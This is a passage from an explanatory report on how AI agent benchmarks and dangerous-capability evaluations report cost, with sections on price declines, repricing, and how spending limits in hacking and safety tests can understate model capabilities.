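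These figures are based on very few successes. One success in 24 attempts would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

Irregular also asks evaluators to state how much they spent on a task before giving up. This is more informative than listing the price of an unsolved task as infinite. If 100 independent attempts at $2 each all fail, the success rate is probably below 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce 100 straight failures only about one time in 20. A success would then cost at least about $67 on average. After a single failed attempt, almost any price is still possible.

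Cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops each attempt. In Irregular's network challenge, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average, but the average over all attempts was $40.18 because failed ones ran to a limit of 1,000 steps. If every success had come within $10, stopping each attempt at that point would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $240. A hypothetical agent shows how this figure changes as the budget grows.

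| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Average spent | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1% | $1.00 | $100 |
| $5 | 10% | $4.78 | $48 |
| $20 | 15% | $17.88 | $119 |

With a budget of $1, the agent rarely has time to finish, but with $5 it often does. With $20, it solves a few more tasks, but most of the extra spending goes to attempts that fail anyway. Raising the budget from $5 to $20 adds $13.10 to the average cost of an attempt and five percentage points to the success rate, so each additional success costs $262. The cost per success falls as long as the next success costs less than the average so far, and rises after that. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the same fall and rise in tests of real models by AISI and Irregular.

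The lowest point on the curve is where an attacker or a buyer should stop. It doesn't show the agent's maximum success rate, which is at least 15% in the example. If an evaluator publishes the cost per success at only one budget, that budget may be on either side of the lowest point, so the evaluator has to state it next to the figure.

Ranking agents by cost per success can be badly misleading. In the results of Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved hacking challenge, at $0.42. It solved only 9.4% of the challenges and refused nearly all the rest because of its safeguards, and those refusals added almost nothing to its total cost. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% but looks almost three times as expensive by this measure, at $1.16 per solved challenge.

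The dollar figures in that comparison also seem to be three times too high. The researchers ran every challenge three times, and they appear to have divided the total bill for all three passes by the average number of challenges solved per pass. DeepSeek V4 Pro's bill was $64.58, but with a cap of $0.75 per attempt, one pass through 39 challenges could hardly have cost more than $29. If so, GPT-5.5's real figure would be about 39 cents. The error would not change the ranking, but dividing the figures by three would give a better estimate of what an attack would cost.

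### How far has the practice spread?

By 2026, many developers of new benchmarks were routinely reporting cost. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can match results published in Nature's journals, gives each agent's average token use and cost in dollars, and describes such reporting as "common practice in agent benchmarks". *DRBench Pro* (2026) lists the average cost of a research report for 16 agents, including $0.21 for Qwen Deep Research and $2.13 for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests judgement about scientific ideas, reports total spending and shows that doubling the number of messages an agent may send often more than doubles the tokens it uses.

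*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) reports cost alongside accuracy for agents that had to work out which property of a simulated machine had changed, such as the bounciness of a ball. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate agent in every condition and cost $1.30 to $1.80 per session, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5.20 to $8.60. The paper plots accuracy against tokens, dollars, time and tool calls, and accuracy did not reliably rise with any of them. It covers only four agents, each in a different scaffold, so the plots are better evidence about those products than about the effect of using more resources.

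Papers don't always include the same things in their costs. *DRBench Pro* counts only model calls. *InferenceBench* (2026), in which agents try to speed up the software that runs language models, also counts the rent for graphics processors, which brings a full evaluation of one agent to roughly $70 to $1,650. *NatureBench* had incomplete logs for some models, so it estimated their output tokens from the length of the text, at four characters per token. All three, and *Proof of Time*, put the cost details in an appendix. Readers can find out how much an agent cost to run, but the cost doesn't affect its rank.

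Model developers have also begun to publish costs, partly because their customers want them. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported at the model's July release that companies were increasingly concerned about their AI bills. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* plots performance at several effort settings and makes many of its claims in terms of cost. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the best score of Anthropic's more expensive Fable 5 at half the cost per task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it beat Fable 5's best result for just over a third of the cost.

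OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published about six weeks later, has tables that give each model's highest score at any effort setting, which is closest to a score at the plateau. The announcement lists token prices, but for OSWorld 2.0 it gives time instead of dollars. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the previous model. A buyer can't tell from the two announcements whether Astra or Opus 5 is better value on this benchmark, because the Opus 5 announcement reports dollars and Astra's reports minutes.

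Measuring in tokens rather than dollars can change the result even within one study. On HAL, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier for accuracy and dollars on only one. Companies have a reason to report whichever unit favors their model, such as tokens for an expensive model that uses few of them, or dollars for a cheap model. Publishing token counts by type, prices and time together would prevent this selective reporting. *Autonomous Research Agents* also describes a proposal to report the energy used per token, on the grounds that prices differ more than tenfold between providers and are a poor guide to the computation's real cost.

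Safety reports include cost less consistently. Irregular names two exceptions to the usual practice of giving only success rates. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost of an attempt on one hacking benchmark, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave the cost per success on Irregular's own challenges. AISI says that some organizations now disclose the limits they place on agents' tokens, turns, time or spending, but that the practice is "not yet consistent".

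It is unclear how common cost reporting is. The closest thing to a survey is still the audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who looked for input and output tokens, tool calls, running time, and dollars at a stated price. The eight agent papers they checked disclosed none of these, but most are too old to show current practice. The 2026 benchmarks that report costs are not a representative sample. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add that companies tend to publish costs more readily than academics do.

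Cost can affect benchmark results even when papers don't report it. Running an agent on all 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench can cost thousands of dollars per model, so researchers often test only some of the tasks. This is sensible, but some papers don't say that they used a subset or how they chose it, and readers then compare their scores with scores from the full set.

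## Do falling prices make cost figures worthless?

A dollar figure on a leaderboard combines the number of tokens an agent used with the market price of a token on a particular day, so it can change even when the agent's token use doesn't. A critic of cost reporting can argue that prices change too fast, and for too many reasons unrelated to the technology, to belong in a scientific measurement.

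The critic's best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, the group found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

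At a decline of 47% a quarter, the price of a given score halves in a little over three months, which is less time than many papers spend in peer review. HAL's 2025 study used prices from 24 September 2025. If its tasks followed the same trend, the cheapest way to match one of its scores would now cost about a twentieth as much.

A model can also have several prices at once. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a model with three at release: the developer's discounted launch price, the developer's price as listed on a comparison site, and the prices resellers charged. An agent could therefore move up a ranking because its model was on promotion. List prices also leave out discounts for caching, delayed batch processing, and large customers, whose contracts are mostly secret.

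### What is getting cheaper?

How fast prices fall depends on what is held constant. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of a model already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Prices adjusted for capability, which Zhu estimated from benchmark scores, fell by about 40% a year, entirely because better models arrived at similar prices.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. They found that prices adjusted for quality fell by about 70% a year, again through new models rather than price cuts. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks and found that reaching a given score became five to ten times cheaper each year.

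| Estimate | What stays the same | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | The model | 7% |
| Zhu | Capability, across all models on sale | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality, on one marketplace | about 70% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, among the models with the best value | 80–90% |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score, at the lowest cost found | 92% |

The figures cover different periods and models, so they conflict less than they seem to. But a leaderboard lists particular models, and for those the relevant figure is the 7%. Kapoor and colleagues note in the HAL paper that o3's price has fallen by 80% since its release, but such cuts are unusual. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing the price of an existing closed model, one whose weights it doesn't release.

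A published cost therefore tends to remain accurate for the model it describes. It becomes less useful as newer models offer the same performance for less, but newer models also surpass old accuracy scores, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop measuring accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halved within twelve weeks of its initial rise. Many buyers had switched to other models before the old model's price changed. Rapidly falling prices are a good reason to keep adding new models to a leaderboard, which HAL has stopped doing, but not to leave cost out.

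Prices still change often enough to matter for a leaderboard with many models. Zhang and colleagues found that closed models changed price in 4.8% of the months they were on sale. At that rate, a leaderboard with ten such models would need a price update about every two months.

It is also unclear how fast the price of an agent's work is falling. None of Epoch AI's five benchmarks covers the long tasks that people give to agents, such as fixing software or booking travel. Gundlach and colleagues did include SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that the price of reaching a given score fell 4.7-fold each year. But they had only 13 data points, and their 90% confidence interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%. Zhu multiplied prices by the number of tokens models use to complete a set of tasks, and could not establish that the total had fallen. That test was also weak, because it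 applied token counts from mid-2026 to every earlier month.

The number of tokens matters because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI compared prices per million tokens and found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues say their own estimates of the decline are much lower partly because newer models use more tokens.

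### When a price cut changes the ranking

Even an occasional price cut can change which of two agents costs less to run. Suppose agent A solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and agent B solves 62%. B uses a quarter as many tokens, but each token costs six times as much. B is therefore 50% more expensive than A, but it would become the cheaper agent if the price of its tokens fell by more than a third.

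| | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Price per million | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 million | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| B | 62% | 0.5 million | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| B after an 80% price cut | 62% | 0.5 million | $1.20 | $0.60 |

At first both agents are on the Pareto frontier, since A is cheaper and B is more accurate. If the company behind B's model then cuts the model's price by 80%, as OpenAI did with o3, B costs $0.60 and is better on both measures. A drops off the frontier although neither agent has changed. A much smaller cut would have the same effect, because B matches A's cost once the model's price falls to $4 per million tokens.

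Tokens are a more stable unit than money. From the start, B used fewer tokens than A and was more accurate. But a buyer who relied on token counts before the price cut would have dismissed A, which could have saved a third of the money in exchange for two points of accuracy.

HAL shows how much results can differ depending on whether cost is measured in tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the token frontier three times but the dollar frontier only once, because it used relatively few tokens on some benchmarks but each token was expensive. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such volatile prices make it hard to plan for the long term from current costs alone.

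Large differences in cost usually survive a price change, though. On AssistantBench, o3 beat Opus 4.1 and cost $15 to run, compared with $385 for Opus 4.1. Before o3's price fell by 80%, the same tokens would have cost about $75, still only about a fifth of the cost of Opus 4.1.

Comparisons between agents that use the same model are safer still. If two agents use *I*₁ and *I*₂ input tokens and *O*₁ and *O*₂ output tokens, the ratio of their costs is

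(*I*₁ × input price + *O*₁ × output price) / (*I*₂ × input price + *O*₂ × output price)

Whatever the prices, this ratio lies between *I*₁/*I*₂ and *O*₁/*O*₂. If one agent uses ten times as many input tokens and eight times as many output tokens as the other, it will always cost eight to ten times as much. Caching adds a third kind of token, but the same reasoning applies. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about the HumanEval experiment that started the debate, in which GPT-4 accounted for nearly all the cost of both the elaborate agents and warming, the simple retry strategy. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming, and a cut in GPT-4's price would have reduced both bills but hardly changed that ratio.

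### Who needs a dollar figure?

Kapoor and colleagues accept part of the objection. They advise researchers to control for computation rather than dollars when evaluating models. A scientific measurement should give the same result next year, but prices change. It should also be fair to competitors, but a large company may be able to charge less simply because it runs more computers.

For downstream evaluation, they think the same features of prices are an advantage. A company choosing a customer service agent needs to know what it will pay this month. If a price has fallen, a ranking that still uses last year's price is wrong for the company's purposes. It doesn't matter to the buyer whether the low price comes from better technology, a bigger data centre or a promotion, at least while the promotion lasts.

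Prices have their faults, but a seller can't redefine them for each chart. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the problem with avoiding dollars using Mixtral, a family of models from the French company Mistral. Mixtral models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B in 2024, it published a chart that plotted performance against these active parameters as a stand-in for cost. On the chart, the smaller Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that Mistral chose the measure because it made its models look better than rivals that use all their parameters for every token.

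Updating prices can't correct the cost figures from a benchmark that uses a model differently than people do. On NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about whole novels, retrieval cost half as much as the full text, but it would be more than 20 times cheaper for readers who ask one question at a time. The novels run from 50,000 words to over a million, with 5 to 100 questions each, so most of the cost depends on how often the model has to process the text. Applying current prices to the benchmark's token counts could therefore still give the wrong answer for a reader's chatbot.

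With caching, the cost gap in this example now depends on how far apart a reader's questions are, as well as on prices. If a reader asked every question while the novel was still in the cache, using the full text would cost roughly a tenth as much for each question after the first. Retrieval would then cost about half as much as the full text, instead of a twentieth. If the reader asked one question a day, the novel would have left the cache each time, and retrieval would still cost about a twentieth as much.

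The distinction between the two kinds of evaluation is useful, but many leaderboards serve both. Researchers and buyers read the same HAL tables, for example. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts next to the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate it. They built a web page where readers can enter the prices they pay and see how the frontier changes. For A and B, recalculating would take a few seconds and cost nothing, whereas rerunning the agents would mean paying for every task again.

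### Would another unit be better?

Evaluators could report only tokens, which price changes don't affect. This works well for comparing agents that use the same model, but it is less useful across models. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and HAL's developers found that providers also count tokens differently. A token from a large model also takes far more computation to produce than one from a small model. OpenAI charges 100 times as much for input to GPT-6 Astra as for input to GPT-6 Luna, but a token count would treat the two as equal. Token counts therefore favour the largest and most expensive models, which often need fewer tokens.

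Counting arithmetic operations would correct for the size of the model. As a rough rule, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token. But most leading companies don't publish their models' parameter counts, so outsiders can't do the calculation. A count of operations also leaves out much of what makes a model expensive to run, including memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's measure of the capacity to run models accounts for both. According to the group's list of publications, *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

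Time is easy to understand, and users care about it for its own sake. But waiting for busy providers distorts the measurements, as it did on HAL. A provider may also charge more to run the same model faster, so a comparison by time alone would reward whoever paid for the faster service.

Energy is a more physical measure than price, but outsiders can rarely determine how much a company's data centre uses for one task. Energy figures also go out of date, because newer chips and better models do the same work with less energy. Gundlach and colleagues cite measurements in which energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 even with the hardware held constant. The energy needed for a given level of performance therefore also falls over time, though more slowly than the price.

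No unit is both permanent and comparable across models. Dollars have the practical advantage of combining different models and paid tools in a single total. If an agent uses a cheap model for easy steps, an expensive one for hard steps and a search engine in between, its total token count isn't meaningful, but its total dollar cost is. The best compromise is to publish the dollar cost for today's readers and the underlying quantities for later ones.

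### What does repricing require?

To reprice an old result, a reader needs to calculate

new cost = sum over models and token types of (tokens used × current price) + current charges for tools

The input and output token totals that Kapoor and colleagues asked for in 2024 are no longer enough to work out what a run costs. The hypothetical 30-call rollout on GPT-6 Sol, for example, costs $0.51 with caching and $2.49 without it. A reader who has only the two totals can't tell which figure is right, and the nearly fivefold difference is about as large as the effect of an 80% price cut.

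Gundlach and colleagues ran into such gaps when they tried to reconstruct the cost of old benchmark runs. Cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers could find no record of past cached-token prices and had to use current ones. Epoch AI had often run a benchmark 8 to 16 times and published only the total number of tokens, so the researchers divided that total by the number of runs. They also had to discard results that did not specify the model version.

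A record that someone can reprice should therefore include:

- the exact version of each model and the company that hosted it
- separate counts for each model of new input, cache writes, cache reads and output, including any reasoning the user doesn't see
- the number of tasks and attempts that the counts cover
- the number of searches or other paid services the agent used
- the date of the run, the prices applied and any discounts
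- any spending limit, and which attempts reached it

The host matters because two companies may sell different versions of a model under the same name. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter could send requests to hosts that had quantized the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Quantizing makes a model cheaper to run but can also change its answers. A reader who combined the full version's accuracy with a quantized version's price would understate what that accuracy costs.

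Most of this information is already in the logs that a provider returns with each call. The exceptions are private discounts, which a company may have promised to keep secret. In that case, it is better to publish the list price, since readers can pay it.

Repricing shows what the same actions would cost today, but an agent might act differently at today's prices. In the security tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the software stopped most agents once an attempt had cost $2.10. If the model's price fell by 80%, the same limit would allow five times as many tokens, and no log of the original run can show what the agent would have done with them. If the price rose instead, a reader could find the point in each log where the money would have run out. An evaluator who wants results to last should therefore set generous limits, or set them in tokens or steps.

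Designs go out of date for a similar reason. When the price difference between two models is large, it makes sense for an agent to try the cheap one first and use the expensive one only after a failure. If the expensive model became nearly as cheap, a developer would probably use it from the start. Recalculating the old design's cost at the new prices would then overstate the cost of reaching the same accuracy.

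### Why bills can rise while prices fall

Cost is still worth measuring as prices fall, because developers also use more computation to reach higher scores. If people only wanted the scores that AI could reach last year, cost might soon be too small to bother measuring. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example of how both can be true, computation becomes ten times cheaper, but the next percentage point of accuracy takes 100 times as much of it, so reaching the new record costs ten times more than reaching the old one did.

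The average cost of evaluating a model has not fallen either. In their data, the cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant on average from April 2024 to November 2025, and for some models it reached thousands of dollars.

They also tried to measure how much benchmark progress came with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, scores among the best-value models improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of the run constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on SWE-bench Verified and a set of competition mathematics problems. The GPQA Diamond result depends on which models they include. Among the seven models that set a new record, holding cost constant made no difference, though seven models are too few to separate the effect of spending from the passage of time.

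Researchers also disagree about how long these high costs last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, helps mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to keep paying for the gains. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so a result that is expensive today may soon be affordable. The two positions describe different customers. A customer content with last year's best score can expect to pay much less for it this year, while one who always wants the current best may pay more each time.

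## Should tests for dangerous capabilities limit what an agent spends?

Companies and governments test new models to find out whether they could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. The results influence whether a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds. A spending limit that is too low drops a good agent a few places on an ordinary leaderboard, but in a safety test it could lead a company to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

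An agent that fails with $2 to spend might succeed for a criminal or a hostile government willing to spend $2,000. Cerruti warns in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model that seems safe in testing may be unsafe once adversaries use far more computation than the tester did. The size of this risk depends on how often agents that fail on a small budget succeed on a larger one.

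### Larger budgets in hacking tests

In hacking tests, larger budgets rarely improved agents' results until late 2025. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that earlier models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and the testing company Irregular reported that this had changed. Each had run part of its private collection of hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. AISI's agents also had a compaction tool, which condenses an agent's history so that it can keep working after the full history becomes too long for the model to read at once.

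The newer models productively used token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks.

The extra tokens were not expensive. An attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100 per attempt. At $10 per attempt, running each of the 71 tasks in AISI's later hacking tests five times would cost $3,550, a small sum for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

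Going further soon becomes expensive, because AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. If *s*(*B*) is the success rate at a budget of *B* tokens and *g* is the gain per doubling, then

*s*(*B*) = *s*(*B*₀) + *g* × log₂(*B*/*B*₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between the two, so *g* is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. If an attempt that used 50 million tokens cost $60, one that used 1.25 billion would cost $1,500.

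AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates. It also could not fully separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds.

### How the budget changes the trend

A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* described the effect in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours succeeds four times out of five on tasks that would take that person two hours, and less often on longer ones. The March study used 50% horizons and the later one used 80% horizons, so their figures are not comparable.

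AISI estimated horizons from success rates on its hacking tasks. For lower token budgets, it counted only the successes that agents had reached within the budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of another recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using the lower budget and a longer period, AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or grew almost sixfold in a year. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year. A government that relied on the low-budget tests would have much less time to prepare than it thought.

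The trend changes because long tasks need more tokens. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the latter from METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do. This number varied a lot but rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A fixed token limit therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

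As models improve, they can complete longer tasks, so a spending limit that was once generous becomes too low to show their full abilities. If an evaluator keeps the same limit for years to make results comparable, later results may reflect the limit rather than what the models can do.

### Where scores levelled off

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger budgets matter outside hacking. The researchers, all at AISI, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks and added existing AISI results from two hacking benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

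In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold and attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the agent learned after each answer whether the answer was correct or, on benchmarks with partial credit, how good it was. In the other, the agent learned only that its answer had been received. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if the agent kept giving essentially the same answer.

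The table shows the average rise in scores across the models and both conditions when the budget rose from the highest level that published evaluations typically allow to the level in the experiment. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
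|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

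McFadyen and colleagues conclude that spending beyond typical budgets would gain little on the two software benchmarks. The last column suggests a different reason for each. SWE-Bench Pro scores had nearly stopped rising. Terminal-Bench scores were still rising almost as steeply as those on FrontierMath, but the tested budget was only 37% above the typical one.

This also explains why AISI, which started from a much lower budget, reports a performance gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

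The averages combine models with very different results, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, the clearest exception to the general pattern, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, perhaps because an agent with no tools and no patient to examine can do little with extra time.

To decide whether a score–cost curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. They treated a curve as still rising if

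(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2 ≥ 1

or one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all ten models with results on AISI's 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The rule is easy to satisfy, though. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, one more success adds 0.28 points to the score, so two late successes out of 355 attempts are enough. The result shows that agents were still solving some tasks near the limit, but a budget of 100 million might not have raised their scores by much.

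The Last Ones had a limit of 100 million tokens, and three of the five models tested were still improving when they reached it. The other two had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have gone as far as it could early on, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, apparently levelled off because it had already completed most of the 32 steps.

A low limit also hides differences between models. McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between generations into solving new tasks, solving tasks more reliably, and solving them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that could be compared, solved them more reliably on five, and used significantly fewer tokens on only four. Much of the improvement therefore appeared only at large budgets, where models had enough tokens to finish harder tasks.

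### Is success on the fiftieth attempt an ability?

Kapoor and colleagues called retrying scientifically meaningless. McFadyen and colleagues let agents answer each task hundreds of times and counted it as solved if any answer was right. On the five main benchmarks, the extra answers raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first answer alone.

Each group is right about its own question. Kapoor and colleagues were looking for better designs, and since anyone can add retries to any design, a gain from retries doesn't show that a design is better. A safety tester wants to know whether someone with access to the model could get a working result, and a successful attack does the same harm however many attempts came before it.

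Repeated attempts help only someone who can recognize a success. Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, which are independent and cost $10 each. Fifty attempts cost $500 and have a 92% chance of including at least one success, which someone who can check the results can then find. Someone who can't check and has to pick a result at random has a 5% chance of picking a success, however many attempts they buy.

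On two benchmarks, agents gained more from answering again when they were told whether their previous answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering again added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The difference was not significant on the other three benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic when an outside check exists, as with running code or verifying a formal proof, but less so for open-ended expert questions. A hacker can usually check whether an agent's advice works, but someone asking for help with a biological weapon might need weeks of laboratory work to do so.

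Even the scores without feedback overstate how well the agent would do for a user who cannot check its answers. McFadyen and colleagues still gave the agent credit for its best answer, although neither the agent nor the user would have known which one it was. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall, because models that reached a correct answer kept it. In a small trial, using another language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a user without a perfect check may still gain from repeated attempts.

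In most tests, an agent that fails can try again without consequence. A real defender might notice the first few failures and block further attempts, so the 92% in the example would be too high for a well-guarded target.

More of the disagreement disappears as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On average, ten attempts did better on all five benchmarks. The advantage was 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and it tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt. The pattern is tentative because it comes from only six models, but it suggests that large budgets increasingly go toward sustained work on a hard task. The HumanEval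 argument was about repeated samples of a short program, so it doesn't show that spending on sustained work is meaningless.

The two groups also agree that comparisons should control for cost. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to compare generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. A safety researcher who claims that a new scaffold makes a model more dangerous also needs to compare it with simple retries at the same cost. Otherwise, the danger might come from the spending, in which case anyone could produce it without the scaffold.

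### The $1,000 test

Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who has criticized scores at a single budget, wants safety tests to plot a model's performance against the computation it uses. In his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* at the machine learning conference ICML, he also proposed updating companies' safety frameworks to cover realistic use of large amounts of computation. These frameworks set out which abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them.

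He had made a similar case in February 2026, during a dispute about Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of Google's model for difficult problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that an upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of ARC Prize's puzzles, and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google released the upgrade without any safety results, and that critics asked how it could have skipped them after such a jump in ability. Google replied that its safety framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had done extra testing and would publish the results.

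Brown thought the critics were missing the point. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that anyone could already exceed Deep Think's abilities by building a scaffold that used even more computation. He therefore wanted companies to ask in advance how well a model would do with a very good scaffold and, for example, $1,000 to spend on each task. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, releasing Deep Think would probably not have meaningfully affected safety.

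Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested the original model with one, and if they couldn't, Deep Think was a new ability that needed its own tests. He added that much of the effort in using more computation goes into working out how to use it well. A built-in feature that gives a better answer for $1,000 makes the ability available to people who could never have built the scaffold.

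Later information weakened Brown's example. Mowshowitz reports that the upgraded Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google released slightly later, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* also describes the mode as built on that model. Some of the improvement probably came from the new model, so testing Gemini 3 Pro at $1,000 might not have predicted it. A curve applies to one model, so a company has to measure a new curve when it changes the model.

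Google's tests also suggest that more computation does not always mean more danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Deep Think did "considerably worse" than the ordinary version on cyber tests after accounting for the cost of computation. Even at high levels of spending, it did not appear more capable. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, since Deep Think is only one way to spend more and a long attempt with tools is another. But the model card gives neither the scores nor the amounts spent, so outsiders can't tell how hard Google tried. For biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and AI research, it gives results only for Deep Think, so readers can't compare cheap and expensive use.

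Brown's question is what performance to expect at $1,000 per task. A tester could answer it by spending that much or by projecting from smaller budgets, and AISI is working on methods for projecting. The simplest projection assumes a constant gain each time the budget doubles. If a model scored 20% at $10 per task and 26% at $20, it would reach about 60% at $1,000, because going from $10 to $1,000 takes 6.6 doublings and each adds 6 percentage points.

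Such a projection can be too high or too low. If the curve levelled off at $50, the model would never get past about 34%. A projection that is too low is more dangerous. A tester who ran The Last Ones only with budgets below 30 million tokens would have seen no complete successes, and extrapolating from those results would have given zero at every budget. Counting how many of the 32 steps each agent completed would have given some warning. Projection can save money on tasks with measurable partial progress, but a company should check it with at least a few full-budget runs before relying on it to declare a model safe.

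### Why cheap attempts matter too

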